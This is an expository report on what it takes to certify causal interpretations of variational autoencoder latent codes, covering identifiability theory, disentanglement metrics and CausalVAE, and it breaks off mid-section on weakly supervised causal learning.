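# Certifying causal interpretations of latent factors in variational autoencoders

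## Variational autoencoders, causal models and five claims about a code

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder maps a piece of data, such as a photograph, to a distribution over a short vector of numbers. The decoder maps such a vector back to a photograph. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the design, and people have since used it to compress data, generate new examples and look for structure in unlabelled data.

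Causal language comes in with that last use. Suppose the photographs show a pendulum under a lamp, with its shadow on the floor, and someone who trains a VAE on them notices that raising the second number in the vector makes the pendulum swing to the right. That observation is not nearly enough to show that the second number *is* the pendulum's angle, or that changing it shows what would happen if somebody pushed the pendulum. These are two different claims, and researchers disagree about what it takes to justify either.

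This report calls each coordinate of the vector a *code*. Kingma and Welling used that name for the whole vector, and later papers often call a coordinate a latent factor. A *true factor* is a variable in the world that helped produce the data, such as the position of the lamp. The *mixing function* is the process that turns the true factors into the data, here optics and a camera. The pendulum scene comes from *CausalVAE* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2020). Of its four true factors, the position of the lamp and the angle of the pendulum are causes, and the position and length of the shadow are their effects.

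### How a VAE gets its codes

The two networks rest on the assumption that each photograph $x$ is generated in two steps. First, a vector $z$ is drawn from a fixed distribution, the prior $p(z)$, usually independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Then $x$ is drawn from a distribution $p_\theta(x|z)$, which the decoder computes using its weights $\theta$. Fitting the model means choosing $\theta$ to make the actual photographs probable, which requires an integral over every possible $z$. This integral can't be computed exactly when the decoder is a neural network.

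The encoder is the way round. For each photograph it outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for every code $j$. Together these define a Gaussian $q_\phi(z|x)$ over the vectors that might have produced the picture, where $\phi$ stands for the encoder's weights. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi;x)=\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x|z)\big]-D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

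The first part is the reconstruction term. Encode a photograph, draw a vector from the encoder's distribution, decode it, and check how much probability the decoder gives to the original photograph; $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over such draws. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) term. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, and this one measures how far the encoder's distribution for the photograph lies from the prior. In the Gaussian case it has a simple form:

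$$D_{KL}=\tfrac12\sum_j\big(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\log\sigma_j^2\big).$$

A code with $\mu_j=0$ and $\sigma_j=1$ for every photograph adds nothing to this sum and carries no information about the picture. For the code to carry information, its means must spread out across photographs or its standard deviations must shrink. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) explains that both changes raise the KL term. The code must therefore improve reconstructions enough to offset that increase. Otherwise it goes dead, with $\mu_j=0$ and $\sigma_j=1$ for every photograph.

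The quantity $\mathcal{L}$ is a lower bound on $\log p_\theta(x)$, called the evidence lower bound. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) shows that the gap is exactly the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and $p_\theta(z|x)$, the distribution over vectors that the decoder and the prior jointly imply. Maximising $\mathcal{L}$ therefore makes the photographs more probable and also brings the encoder into line with the decoder. But this second effect only makes the two networks agree with each other. No term in the objective refers to a lamp, and VAEs with quite different codes can fit the data equally well.

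### β-VAE and disentanglement

*Disentanglement* is the degree to which each code carries information about only one true factor. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, tried to increase it by multiplying the KL term in the objective by a number $\beta$ greater than 1. A heavier KL term limits the information in the codes and pushes them towards statistical independence. Higgins and colleagues hypothesised that the most efficient way to describe a picture would then be to put one independent true factor in each code. On photographs of celebrities, with $\beta=250$, they found separate codes for the direction of the head, the expression and the hair style. In an ordinary VAE, the code that turned the head also changed the expression, the glasses and the apparent gender. However, the tighter bottleneck makes reconstructions lose fine detail. Independence is also an imperfect target,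 because independent codes need not line up with true factors, as Higgins and colleagues point out, and because true factors are often dependent, as Yang and colleagues object. For example, a shadow depends on its lamp.

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed three scores, now known as DCI, for measuring disentanglement. Their method needs data with known true factors. One trains a regressor to predict each true factor from the codes, then measures how much each code contributed to each prediction. Disentanglement is high if each code matters for only one true factor. Completeness is high if a single code suffices to predict each true factor. Informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are. For the pendulum scene, a code that matters only for the lamp gets a disentanglement score of 1, and a code that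 matters equally for all four true factors gets 0. A code whose importance splits three to one between lamp and pendulum gets about 0.59.

A code's disentanglement score can depend heavily on the choice of regressor. On pictures of a teapot with five true factors, Eastwood and Williams scored a VAE at 0.86 and a β-VAE at 0.90 with random forests. With a linear regressor, the same codes scored 0.67 and 0.66, which reverses the order of the two models.

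### Seeing, intervening and asking what would have been

DCI measures association between codes and true factors. For causes one needs a structural causal model (SCM), which *Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models* (2024) defines as a set of equations, one per variable, together with a distribution over noise. Each equation gives a variable as a function of its direct causes and its own noise. For the pendulum scene, write $L$ for the lamp's position, $A$ for the pendulum's angle, $P$ for the shadow's position and $S$ for its length:

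$$L:=U_L,\qquad A:=U_A,\qquad P:=f_P(L,A,U_P),\qquad S:=f_S(L,A,U_S).$$

The $U$ terms are noise, standing for whatever the model leaves out, such as a bump in the floor. The sign $:=$ denotes a one-way assignment. The lamp and pendulum determine the shadow, and rearranging the equation does not make the shadow determine the lamp. Drawing an arrow from each cause to each of its effects gives the causal graph.

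An intervention changes at least one of the equations from outside. A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from all its causes. It is written with the do-operator, so $do(S=30)$ means replacing the equation for $S$ with $S:=30$. A soft intervention only alters how the variable depends on its causes. Laying a thick carpet would be a soft intervention on the shadow's length, which would still depend on the lamp and pendulum but through a different function.

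Observing the shadow's length and setting it have different implications for the pendulum. Under a high lamp, a long shadow in a photograph is evidence that the pendulum has swung far from the vertical, so $P(A\,|\,S=30)$ differs from $P(A)$. If somebody instead blocks the real shadow and paints a 30-centimetre stripe in its place, the pendulum does not move, so $P(A\,|\,do(S=30))$ equals $P(A)$. But the lamp and pendulum have no causes of their own in this model and their noise terms are independent, so observing $A=20$ and setting $A=20$ lead to the same expectations about the shadow. A model that had captured only correlations could therefore pass any test that moved only the lamp and the pendulum.

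A counterfactual concerns one particular case. Fix the lamp and take an invented equation, $S:=4+0.2A+U_S$, with the length in centimetres, the angle in degrees and noise that averages zero. One photograph shows $A=10$ and $S=7$. How long would the shadow have been in that photograph, had the angle been 20? The standard procedure has three steps:

- Abduction: infer the noise from what happened. The equation without noise gives 6, so on this occasion $U_S=1$.
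- Action: replace the equation for the angle with $A:=20$.
- Prediction: compute the shadow again with the inferred noise, $4+4+1=9$.

The corresponding question about an intervention is how long the shadow is on average when somebody sets the angle to 20, and the answer is 8. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes these levels as seeing, doing and imagining, and names the hierarchy after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who discovered it.

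### Two causal systems

A trained VAE is itself a causal system. The input determines the codes (up to the random draw), and the codes determine the output. Setting a code to 2 and running the decoder is an intervention on that system, and a very clean one, because an experimenter can overwrite any number in the network and repeat the run exactly.

The lamp, the pendulum, the floor and the camera form another causal system. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, write it as an SCM over the true factors followed by a mixing function, and they use separate symbols for the codes that an encoder later computes. Put end to end, the two systems look like this, with $v$ for the true factors and $\hat{x}$ for the decoder's output:

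$$v\;\rightarrow\;x\;\rightarrow\;z\;\rightarrow\;\hat{x}.$$

The encoder computes the codes from the photograph, so overwriting one of them changes $\hat{x}$ but not the lamp. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) likewise treats representations in general as functions of the data, not as extra variables in the SCM of the world.

Confusing the network with the scene it models leads to mistakes. Suppose one code tracks the pendulum's angle and another tracks the length of its shadow. An ordinary VAE has no arrows among its codes, so changing the angle code leaves the shadow code unchanged, and the decoder draws the pendulum in a new position with its old shadow. This result is correct for the network but wrong as a forecast of what a push would do to the scene.

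### Five claims

People who say that a code "means" the pendulum's angle may have any of the following in mind.

1. *Changing the code changes the output.* This concerns the decoder alone. One can check it with a latent sweep, which moves one code through a range of values while the others stay fixed, or with an average of the resulting changes, such as Causal Effect Strength (CES). Dead codes fail.

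2. *It changes one attribute only.* The pendulum swings, and the lamp and the colour of the wall stay as they were. The head-turning code in the ordinary VAE of Higgins and colleagues fails here, since it changed the glasses too. The claim is still about the decoder's output, but it now depends on a list of attributes that somebody has drawn up, and a change in something missing from the list will go unnoticed.

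3. *The code matches one true factor up to rescaling.* This is the first claim that reaches outside the network. Formally, $z_i=h(v_j)$ for some invertible function $h$ of one variable. The code may run backwards or stretch the scale unevenly, but it may not lose anything about the true factor or mix in another one. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, proved that perfect scores on all three parts of DCI imply such a match for every code, provided that there are as many codes as true factors and that the regressor and its measure of importance meet certain conditions. Sometimes the match is out of reach for reasons of geometry. The teapot of Eastwood and Williams could turn full circle, and a single code with a Gaussian prior cannot represent a circle accurately; several codes came to resemble sines and cosines of the angle.

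4. *Arrows among the codes predict the effects of interventions in the world.* The model now needs an SCM over its codes. In that SCM, setting the pendulum code must shift the shadow codes, and setting a shadow code must leave the pendulum code alone. The real scene must then behave the same way when somebody pushes the pendulum or paints the floor. As *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) notes, questions of this kind require knowledge beyond observations, because the answers rest on assumptions about the process that generated the data.

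5. *The model gives correct counterfactuals for an individual case.* Getting every intervention right is not enough for this. Take the invented equation for the shadow and alter it so that the noise enters with a minus sign whenever the angle exceeds 15 degrees. If the noise is symmetric around zero, the distribution of lengths at each angle stays exactly as it was, and no experiment that sets the angle and measures the shadow can tell the two equations apart. For the photograph with $A=10$ and $S=7$, however, the altered equation gives $4+4-1=7$ where the original gave 9.

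Higher-numbered claims are more ambitious, but they do not always imply the lower ones. Suppose a VAE's first code equals the pendulum's angle and its second equals the angle plus the lamp's position. Claim 3 holds for the first code. But if that code is raised while the second stays fixed, the decoder has to move the lamp back by the same amount to keep the sum constant, so claim 2 fails. This problem disappears if claim 3 holds for every code and the decoder inverts the encoder, which is a reason to assess codes together.

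To *certify* a claim is to support it with written assumptions and a test that the claim could have failed. For claim 3, the assumptions might be that the photographs come from a renderer with four known true factors and that later photographs will come from the same renderer. The test might be to compare codes with true factors on held-out pictures, which a code that mixed lamp and pendulum would fail. Watching a sweep and naming the code falls far short of this, although Eastwood and Williams reported in 2018 that visual inspection was still the standard way to evaluate such models. Claim 5 is hard to certify because *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) holds that nobody can observe a counterfactual and that counterfactuals are therefore unfalsifiable. A simulator partly solves this problem, because an experimenter can keep the noise fixed and rerun the same case with a different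 angle.

Two approaches aim to establish claims like these. The built-in approach trains a VAE with causal structure in its model, supervision or data. In CausalVAE, for example, Yang and colleagues put a layer that works as an SCM between the encoder and decoder, and they train it with labels for the true factors. The post-hoc approach intervenes on the inputs, codes or activations of an already trained VAE. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, and they present their tools as applicable to any trained VAE without changes to its architecture.

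## Why a good fit leaves the meaning of codes open

Supporters of the built-in and post-hoc approaches agree that for any VAE that fits a set of photographs well, infinitely many others fit equally well with different codes. Collecting more photographs of the same kind does not help to choose among them. Determining what a code means requires further assumptions or a different kind of data.

### Turning the codes

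Suppose a VAE has two codes, $z_1$ for the lamp's position and $z_2$ for the pendulum's angle, with independent standard Gaussians as the prior. Build a second VAE by turning the codes through 45 degrees:

$$z_1'=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2'=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

The new decoder first rotates the code vector back and then runs the old decoder. A photograph that had the codes $(1,1)$ now has $(1.41,0)$, which the new decoder converts back to $(1,1)$ to draw the same picture. The prior gives both vectors the same density, because the density of a standard Gaussian depends only on distance from the origin, which is 1.41 in both cases. The same is true of every other vector, so the two models give every photograph the same probability. But sweeping $z_1'$ moves the lamp and the pendulum together, and neither new code stands for either of them.

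*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) proves this for every rotation and every rotationally symmetric prior. It also shows that the evidence lower bound stays the same if the encoder's distribution rotates with the codes. The main defence of VAEs starts from the fact that ordinary encoders don't meet this condition.

### The impossibility theorem

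Gaussian priors make the argument easy, but it does not depend on them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, take any prior with at least two independent codes and a density $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$. They prove that there are infinitely many invertible maps $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, while every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$ almost everywhere. Their proof builds the maps explicitly:

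- Replace each code by its quantile, which gives independent uniform variables.
- Convert each quantile to the standard Gaussian value at that quantile.
- Multiply the vector by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries.
- Undo the second step, then the first.

With a standard Gaussian prior, only the multiplication has an effect, so the construction simply rotates the codes. A decoder that first applies $f^{-1}$ produces the same photographs from the new codes. Suppose a method that uses only photographs finds codes that perfectly match the true factors of one of these models. The same codes completely mix the other model's factors. Both models imply the same distribution of photographs, so the method could not distinguish them.

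The result builds on independent component analysis (ICA), the problem of recovering independent signals from mixtures of them. ICA can separate non-Gaussian signals if the mixing is linear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that nonlinear mixtures cannot be separated this way without further constraints, and a VAE's decoder is nonlinear. Locatello and colleagues credit this earlier work and claim that their main new contribution is the explicit construction of completely entangled codes.

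In *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026) give the general form of the problem. If $x=f(z)+\varepsilon$, then for any invertible map $\xi$ one can also write $x=(f\circ\xi^{-1})(\xi(z))+\varepsilon$. The solution is to restrict the admissible mixing functions and factor distributions until few maps $\xi$ keep the model within the restrictions. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out success in practice. Locatello and colleagues conclude that one needs assumptions about both the model, so that training settles on particular codes, and the data, so that those codes are the right ones.

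### One distribution, two causal directions

The same freedom can reverse an arrow. Keep the pendulum still, and let $Z_1$ be the lamp's position and $Z_2$ the shadow's position, both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with signs chosen so that they rise together. The capital letters here denote true factors, and $U$ and $V$ denote independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The true model is

$$Z_1:=U_1,\qquad Z_2:=0.8\,Z_1+0.6\,U_2,$$

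and a reversed model, in which the shadow moves the lamp, is

$$Z_2:=V_2,\qquad Z_1:=0.8\,Z_2+0.6\,V_1.$$

In both models each factor has variance 1, either directly or as the sum $0.64+0.36$, and the covariance is 0.8. Means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution, so the joint distributions are identical, and the same camera would produce the same distribution of photographs from either model. If we observe $Z_1=1$, the expected value of $Z_2$ is 0.8 under both models. But setting $Z_1$ to 1 moves the mean of $Z_2$ to 0.8 in the true model and leaves it at 0 in the reversed one, because there the lamp has no effect on the shadow.

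A VAE with an independent prior can't use $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ themselves as its codes without losing fit, since they are correlated. It can use the noise terms. The two sets of noise terms are related by

$$V_1=0.6\,U_1-0.8\,U_2,\qquad V_2=0.8\,U_1+0.6\,U_2,$$

which is a rotation through about 53 degrees. Two VAEs, one with the $U$s as codes and one with the $V$s, therefore have equal likelihood, but their latent sweeps look quite different:

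| Code raised by 1 | Change in $Z_1$ (lamp) | Change in $Z_2$ (shadow) |
|---|---|---|
| $U_1$ | 1 | 0.8 |
| $U_2$ | 0 | 0.6 |
| $V_1$ | 0.6 | 0 |
| $V_2$ | 0.8 | 1 |

Sweeping $U_1$ changes both factors by the amounts that physically moving the lamp would. Sweeping $V_2$ also changes both, but someone who treated that sweep as an experiment would wrongly conclude that moving the shadow moves the lamp. CES averages such changes, so it has the same ambiguity. A sweep that changes two attributes also does not necessarily indicate a badly mixed code, since $U_1$ changes both even though it equals the lamp's position exactly.

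Labels for both factors would not determine the causal direction here, because knowing $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ in every photograph gives only their joint distribution. Two causal graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences. Zhang and colleagues recall the standard criterion that the graphs must connect the same pairs of variables and agree on where two unconnected causes share an effect. With two variables and one arrow, both directions meet this criterion. Gaussian noise only simplifies the arithmetic, because with unrestricted equations one can write any joint distribution of two variables with the arrow pointing either way.

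### What an identifiability result leaves undetermined

A model is identifiable if all versions that fit equally well agree on the codes, up to stated ambiguities. Theorems that restore identifiability, for instance by using data from interventions, differ in how much ambiguity they leave. Li and colleagues define two common cases, in which the codes agree either up to order and elementwise rescaling or up to blocks. In a third case, they agree up to an affine map.

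For each case, the table shows how the codes $z$ relate to the true factors $v$ and which of the five claims about a code follow, assuming that every true factor is visible in the picture and that the decoder inverts the encoder.

| Ambiguity | Relation | Claims that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Order and elementwise rescaling | $z_j=\psi_j(v_{\pi(j)})$, with $\pi$ a reordering and each $\psi_j$ invertible | Changes the output (1), changes one attribute only (2), matches one true factor (3) |
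| Affine map | $z=Av+b$, with $A$ an invertible matrix | Changes the output (1) |
| Blocks | $z_{B_k}=\Psi_k(v_{B_{\pi(k)}})$, with each $\Psi_k$ invertible on its group | Changes the output (1); claims 2 and 3 for whole groups of codes |
| Any invertible map that preserves the prior | $z=f(v)$ | Changes the output (1) |

A few labels can remove an affine ambiguity. With four true factors, $A$ and $b$ contain 20 unknown numbers, and five photographs with exact labels for all four factors are generally enough to solve for them. Ambiguity within a block is harder to remove. If lamp and pendulum share a block, we know that the two codes jointly describe the causes of the shadow, but not which code describes the lamp, and the map inside the block may be any invertible function. Li and colleagues nevertheless call block identifiability the more realistic target in many cases.

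Agreement up to order and rescaling does not establish which code represents the lamp, or how many centimetres a code value of 2 corresponds to. Zhang and colleagues report that the scale of continuous factors remains ambiguous even in a fully linear model with perfect interventions on single variables. They argue for discrete codes partly because suitable assumptions can leave only the order of discrete factors undetermined.

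None of the four cases establishes that arrows among the codes predict the effects of interventions (claim 4), because in the two-factor example the arrow is undetermined even though the factors are known perfectly. A result that also fixes the graph and its equations can support claim 4 if the rescaling is carried through, but it would not be enough for counterfactuals (claim 5).

### Seeds, settings and 12,000 models

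Theorems about all possible models might have little to do with the models people train. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 VAEs. They used six methods from the period, including β-VAE, that each add a penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. They ran each method on seven image data sets at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds per combination. Every model had the same network architecture and ten codes. The researchers used the images' known true factors only for scoring.

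The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, leaving 41% to the random seed. A lucky seed with a bad setting often scored higher than an unlucky seed with a good one. The penalties reduced the correlation among codes sampled from the encoder. But people usually take the encoder's mean as the code, and for several methods a stronger penalty made the means more correlated.

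Variation between seeds doesn't prove that the theorem is responsible, since training can also get stuck in poor solutions. But if poor solutions were the only cause, the runs that fit better should also have been better disentangled. Locatello and colleagues found no consistent relation between disentanglement and reconstruction error, the KL term or the evidence lower bound. Reusing settings chosen on a labelled data set helped little more. When they chose a setting by one score on one data set and evaluated it by a different score on a different data set, it matched or beat a random choice in 54.9% of trials.

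The study's methods are now dated, and the paper notes that it tested only convolutional networks, used mostly synthetic images, and covered a small number of independent factors. The journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), added images of a real robotic arm and reported the same 37% and 59%. It still described choosing a good model without labels as an unsolved problem.

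### When the true factors are correlated

Independent factors are the favourable case. Under the impossibility theorem, disentangled codes are one option among many that fit equally well, but they can fit worse when the true factors are dependent. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) prove this in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. If the prior makes the codes independent, the true factors are dependent, and a smooth invertible map turns one distribution into the other, a model can reach the best possible likelihood only if its codes are entangled.

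In the lamp and shadow example, a VAE that used $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ as independent codes would generate combinations of lamp and shadow that the photographs rarely contain. Its average log-likelihood would be lower by $-\tfrac12\ln(1-0.8^2)\approx0.51$ per photograph, so anyone selecting models by fit would reject it.

Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models to see how much this matters in practice. Most used the same six methods as Locatello and colleagues, on data sets where Träuble and colleagues had correlated one pair of factors. On Shapes3D, a set of rendered objects in a room, they linked an object's size to the viewing angle. Their score for how hard the pair was to separate rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.38 at the strongest setting, while typical uncorrelated pairs stayed around 0.09. The score rose much less on the other two data sets for which they tabulated it, from 0.11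 to 0.17 for simple two-dimensional shapes and from 0.16 to 0.20 for the robotic arm. Even the model with the best DCI score among the 180 trained on the strongly correlated Shapes3D data had two codes that mixed size and angle, one running along the line of correlation and the other across it.

The entanglement could often be corrected. On Shapes3D, fitting a linear regression to 100 labelled images after training cut the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor frequently produced perfect DCI scores. The models with entangled codes could also reconstruct combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training, so entangled codes do not necessarily mean that the decoder has only memorised the correlation.

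*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that no encoder can put correlated factors into independent parts of a representation, even with labels for every factor. It proposes aiming for conditional independence instead.

### The axes that VAEs favour

VAEs sometimes find sensible codes without labels, like the code for head rotation that Higgins and colleagues found in photographs of faces. Rolínek and colleagues trace this to a shortcut in the encoder, which ordinarily outputs one standard deviation per code and no covariances. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.1 for the lamp and 0.5 for the pendulum. After the 45-degree turn, the noise in the two new codes has variance 0.13 each and covariance 0.12. The encoder can't represent that covariance, so the turned model has a lower evidence lower bound even though its likelihood is the same.

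The encoder's noise makes training favour some axes over others. Let $J_j$, column $j$ of the decoder's Jacobian $J$, be the change in the picture per unit change in code $j$. If the noise in code $j$ has a small standard deviation $\sigma_j$, the expected squared error is about $\sum_j\sigma_j^2\|J_j\|^2$. The KL term limits the total precision, so training gives small $\sigma_j$ to the codes with large effects. When precision is divided optimally, the remaining error depends on the product of the lengths $\|J_j\|$. Rotating the codes does not change the volume that these columns span, and for a given volume the product is smallest when the columns are at right angles. Training therefore favours codes whose effects on the pixels are orthogonal. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, does the same for linear models.

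The argument assumes that each code is either precise or dead, and that the decoder is roughly linear across the width of the noise. Rolínek and colleagues found that the first condition held for over 90% of training time on all five data sets they tried. In a more persuasive control experiment, they gave a β-VAE an encoder with full covariances, which removes the shortcut, and its disentanglement score on images of simple shapes fell from 0.33 to 0.12. Two later papers report similar results. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) reports that a larger β improved disentanglement with the ordinary encoder but not with full covariances. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) reports that disentanglement dropped substantially when only the ordinary encoder's distribution was replaced with a more flexible one.

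Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, turned the bias into a formula. With the best encoder for a given decoder, they proved that

$$\text{ELBO}(x)\approx\log p_\theta(x)-\Big(\sum_j\log\|J_j\|-\log|\det J|\Big).$$

The bracket is zero if the columns of $J$ are orthogonal and positive otherwise. The proof requires a decoder with almost no output noise, an encoder flexible enough to fit any mean and variance, and an invertible decoder with exactly as many pixels as codes. The paper acknowledges that this last condition departs from normal practice. At that point, orthogonality was known to exclude the standard counterexamples from nonlinear ICA, but no one had proved that it fully identifies the codes.

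A preference for certain axes helps recover the true factors only if each factor changes the image in a direction orthogonal to the others. The pendulum scene is unlikely to meet this condition, since moving the lamp and moving the pendulum both shift the shadow's pixels.

Correlation between the factors causes a problem even when each factor affects different pixels. In the lamp and shadow example, suppose that the picture consists of two numbers, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. With the $U$s as codes, the columns of $J$ are $(1,0.8)$ and $(0,0.6)$, and the bracket is about 0.25. The $V$s get the same penalty, so the bias doesn't favor either causal direction. The penalty is zero for a third set of codes, proportional to $Z_1+Z_2$ and $Z_1-Z_2$. One of these moves the lamp and shadow together and the other moves them in opposite directions, like the two mixed codes that Träuble and colleagues found for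 size and angle. The bias would therefore favor the same codes every time a VAE was trained on this example, but those codes would match neither the factors nor the noise.

This limits what agreement between training runs can establish. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) bases its method for choosing among trained models without labels on the account of Rolínek and colleagues. Such a method can identify models in which the bias has taken effect, but it can't establish whether the favoured axes correspond to the lamp and the shadow, because that depends on the scene.

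## Training with a causal graph and labels

Labels can supply the missing information about the scene. Suppose every photograph of the pendulum comes with labels for all four true factors. Training can then penalise any gap between the second code and the labelled angle. Rotating the codes by 45 degrees doesn't change an ordinary VAE's fit, but with this penalty it moves the codes away from their labels, so the objective can distinguish the rotated model from the original.

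The usual prior makes the codes independent, which conflicts with the labels because the shadow depends on the lamp. The models in this section therefore also contain a small SCM, which lets the codes depend on one another as the labelled concepts do. The SCM supplies the arrows that an ordinary VAE lacks, and without them claim 4, that the model predicts the effects of interventions, can't be stated. A domain expert can also read the causal assumptions in the SCM and object to a particular arrow. These are strong reasons to build in causal structure, at least where somebody knows which concepts matter and can label them.

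### CausalVAE step by step

In the CausalVAE of Yang and colleagues, a matrix $\mathbf{A}$ holds the causal graph. Its entry $A_{ji}$ is the strength of the arrow from concept $j$ to concept $i$, and zero means no arrow. A photograph passes through the model in four steps:

1. The encoder turns the photograph into noise terms $\epsilon$, one per concept, with independent standard Gaussians as their prior.
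2. The causal layer turns noise into concepts by solving $z=\mathbf{A}^Tz+\epsilon$, which gives $z=(I-\mathbf{A}^T)^{-1}\epsilon$.
3. The mask layer recomputes each concept from its direct causes, $z_i=g_i(\mathbf{A}_i\circ z)+\epsilon_i$. Here $\mathbf{A}_i$ lists the weights of the arrows into concept $i$, and the entry-by-entry product $\circ$ zeroes every concept that isn't a direct cause. The function $g_i$ is mildly nonlinear, which made training more stable.
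4. The decoder draws a picture from the result.

The mask layer makes interventions possible. Suppose $g$ is linear, with invented weights of 0.5 from lamp to shadow length and 0.8 from pendulum to shadow length. If the encoder returns noise of 1 for the lamp, 0.5 for the pendulum and 0.2 for the shadow length, then the length code is $0.5+0.4+0.2=1.1$. An intervention on the pendulum fixes its code, here at 0, on both sides of the mask layer. The length code becomes $0.5+0+0.2=0.7$, and the decoder draws the matching shadow. Fixing the length code instead leaves the pendulum code at 0.5, because the graph has no arrow from shadow length to pendulum.

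The noise of 0.2 came from this photograph, so the procedure follows the steps of abduction, action and prediction. Its target is therefore claim 5, correct counterfactuals for an individual case. As written, the equation carries a change only to direct effects in one pass through the mask layer. That is enough for the pendulum scene, but a longer chain would need more passes for the change to reach every descendant.

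During training, the labels $u$ do two jobs. They set the prior for the concepts, which is a Gaussian centred on $u_i$ for concept $i$. The evidence lower bound then has two KL terms, one holding the noise near independent Gaussians and the other holding each concept near its label. The labels also shape the graph, through the loss. Besides the negative evidence lower bound, the loss contains three weighted penalties:

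- $\|u-\sigma(\mathbf{A}^Tu)\|^2$, the error in predicting each label from the labels of its direct causes, where $\sigma$ is a logistic function for binary labels;
- $\sum_i\|z_i-g_i(\mathbf{A}_i\circ z)\|^2$, the same error for the codes;
- $H(\mathbf{A})=\mathrm{tr}\big[(I+c\,\mathbf{A}\circ\mathbf{A})^n\big]-n$, a penalty on cycles, where $n$ is the number of concepts and $c$ a positive constant.

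Each entry in a power of $\mathbf{A}\circ\mathbf{A}$ is a sum of products of squared weights along paths. The diagonal entries include only paths that return to their starting point, so the cycle penalty $H$ is zero exactly when the graph has no cycles. $H$ is also differentiable, so gradient descent can search over graphs without listing them.

Yang and colleagues support the design with a theorem adapted from iVAE, a VAE whose prior depends on side information. If the data come from a model of this form with an invertible decoder, the fit determines each concept up to rescaling and shifting, and the noise up to an invertible linear map. The support for the graph is weaker, because the argument determines $\mathbf{A}$ only up to a class of linearly equivalent matrices. Yang and colleagues state, without a separate proof, that the nonlinear mask and the labels identify the correct matrix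 within that class.

### Pendulums, water and faces

Yang and colleagues tested CausalVAE on two simulated scenes and on photographs. They rendered about 7,000 pictures of the pendulum, drawing the two angles independently and computing the shadow by projection. Another 8,000 pictures show a ball in a cup of water with a hole in its side. The ball's size sets the water level, and the water level and the hole's position determine the jet. The photographs came from CelebA, a collection of some 200,000 celebrity faces with binary labels. One experiment used gender, smiling, open eyes and open mouth, and another used age, gender, baldness and beard.

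The score was the maximal information coefficient (MIC), which measures how strongly a code and a label depend on each other, whatever the shape of the relation. ConditionVAE is a VAE that uses the same labels but has no causal layer. The last column of the table is a CausalVAE without the label-based prior and the mask layer.

| MIC, % | CausalVAE | ConditionVAE | β-VAE | CausalVAE, no labels or mask |
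|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 95.1 | 93.8 | 22.6 | 21.2 |
| Water | 72.1 | 75.5 | 23.6 | 22.8 |
| Faces (smile) | 83.7 | 78.8 | 22.5 | 27.2 |
| Faces (beard) | 92.3 | 89.8 | 22.4 | 11.4 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes with the labels. ConditionVAE scores about as well as CausalVAE. It scores higher on the water scene and lower on the smile data, where the gap is smaller than the reported standard errors of 6.2 and 10.9 points. A high MIC also does not establish claim 3, that a code matches one true factor up to rescaling, because a code can depend strongly on its label and still carry information about other factors. Yang and colleagues gave each concept a vector of four numbers in the simulated scenes and 32 for faces, so they could establish only a match between concepts and blocks of codes.

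The causal layer matters more under intervention. Fixing the pendulum code at 0 kept the pendulum angle nearly constant across pictures, and the shadows moved as the geometry requires. Fixing the code for an open mouth left the smile unchanged, whereas changing the smile also changed the mouth. In ConditionVAE, changing the water level altered the size of the ball, which reverses the causal direction. These comparisons support the causal layer, but Yang and colleagues made them by eye. With a simulator, they could have rendered the scene after each intervention and measured how much the decoder's picture differed from it.

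### Why labels conflict with an independent prior

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* why keeping the ordinary prior and giving the labels more weight is a poor remedy. They study a loss of the form $L_{gen}+\lambda L_{sup}$, where the first term equals the negative evidence lower bound up to a constant and the second measures the gap between codes and labels.

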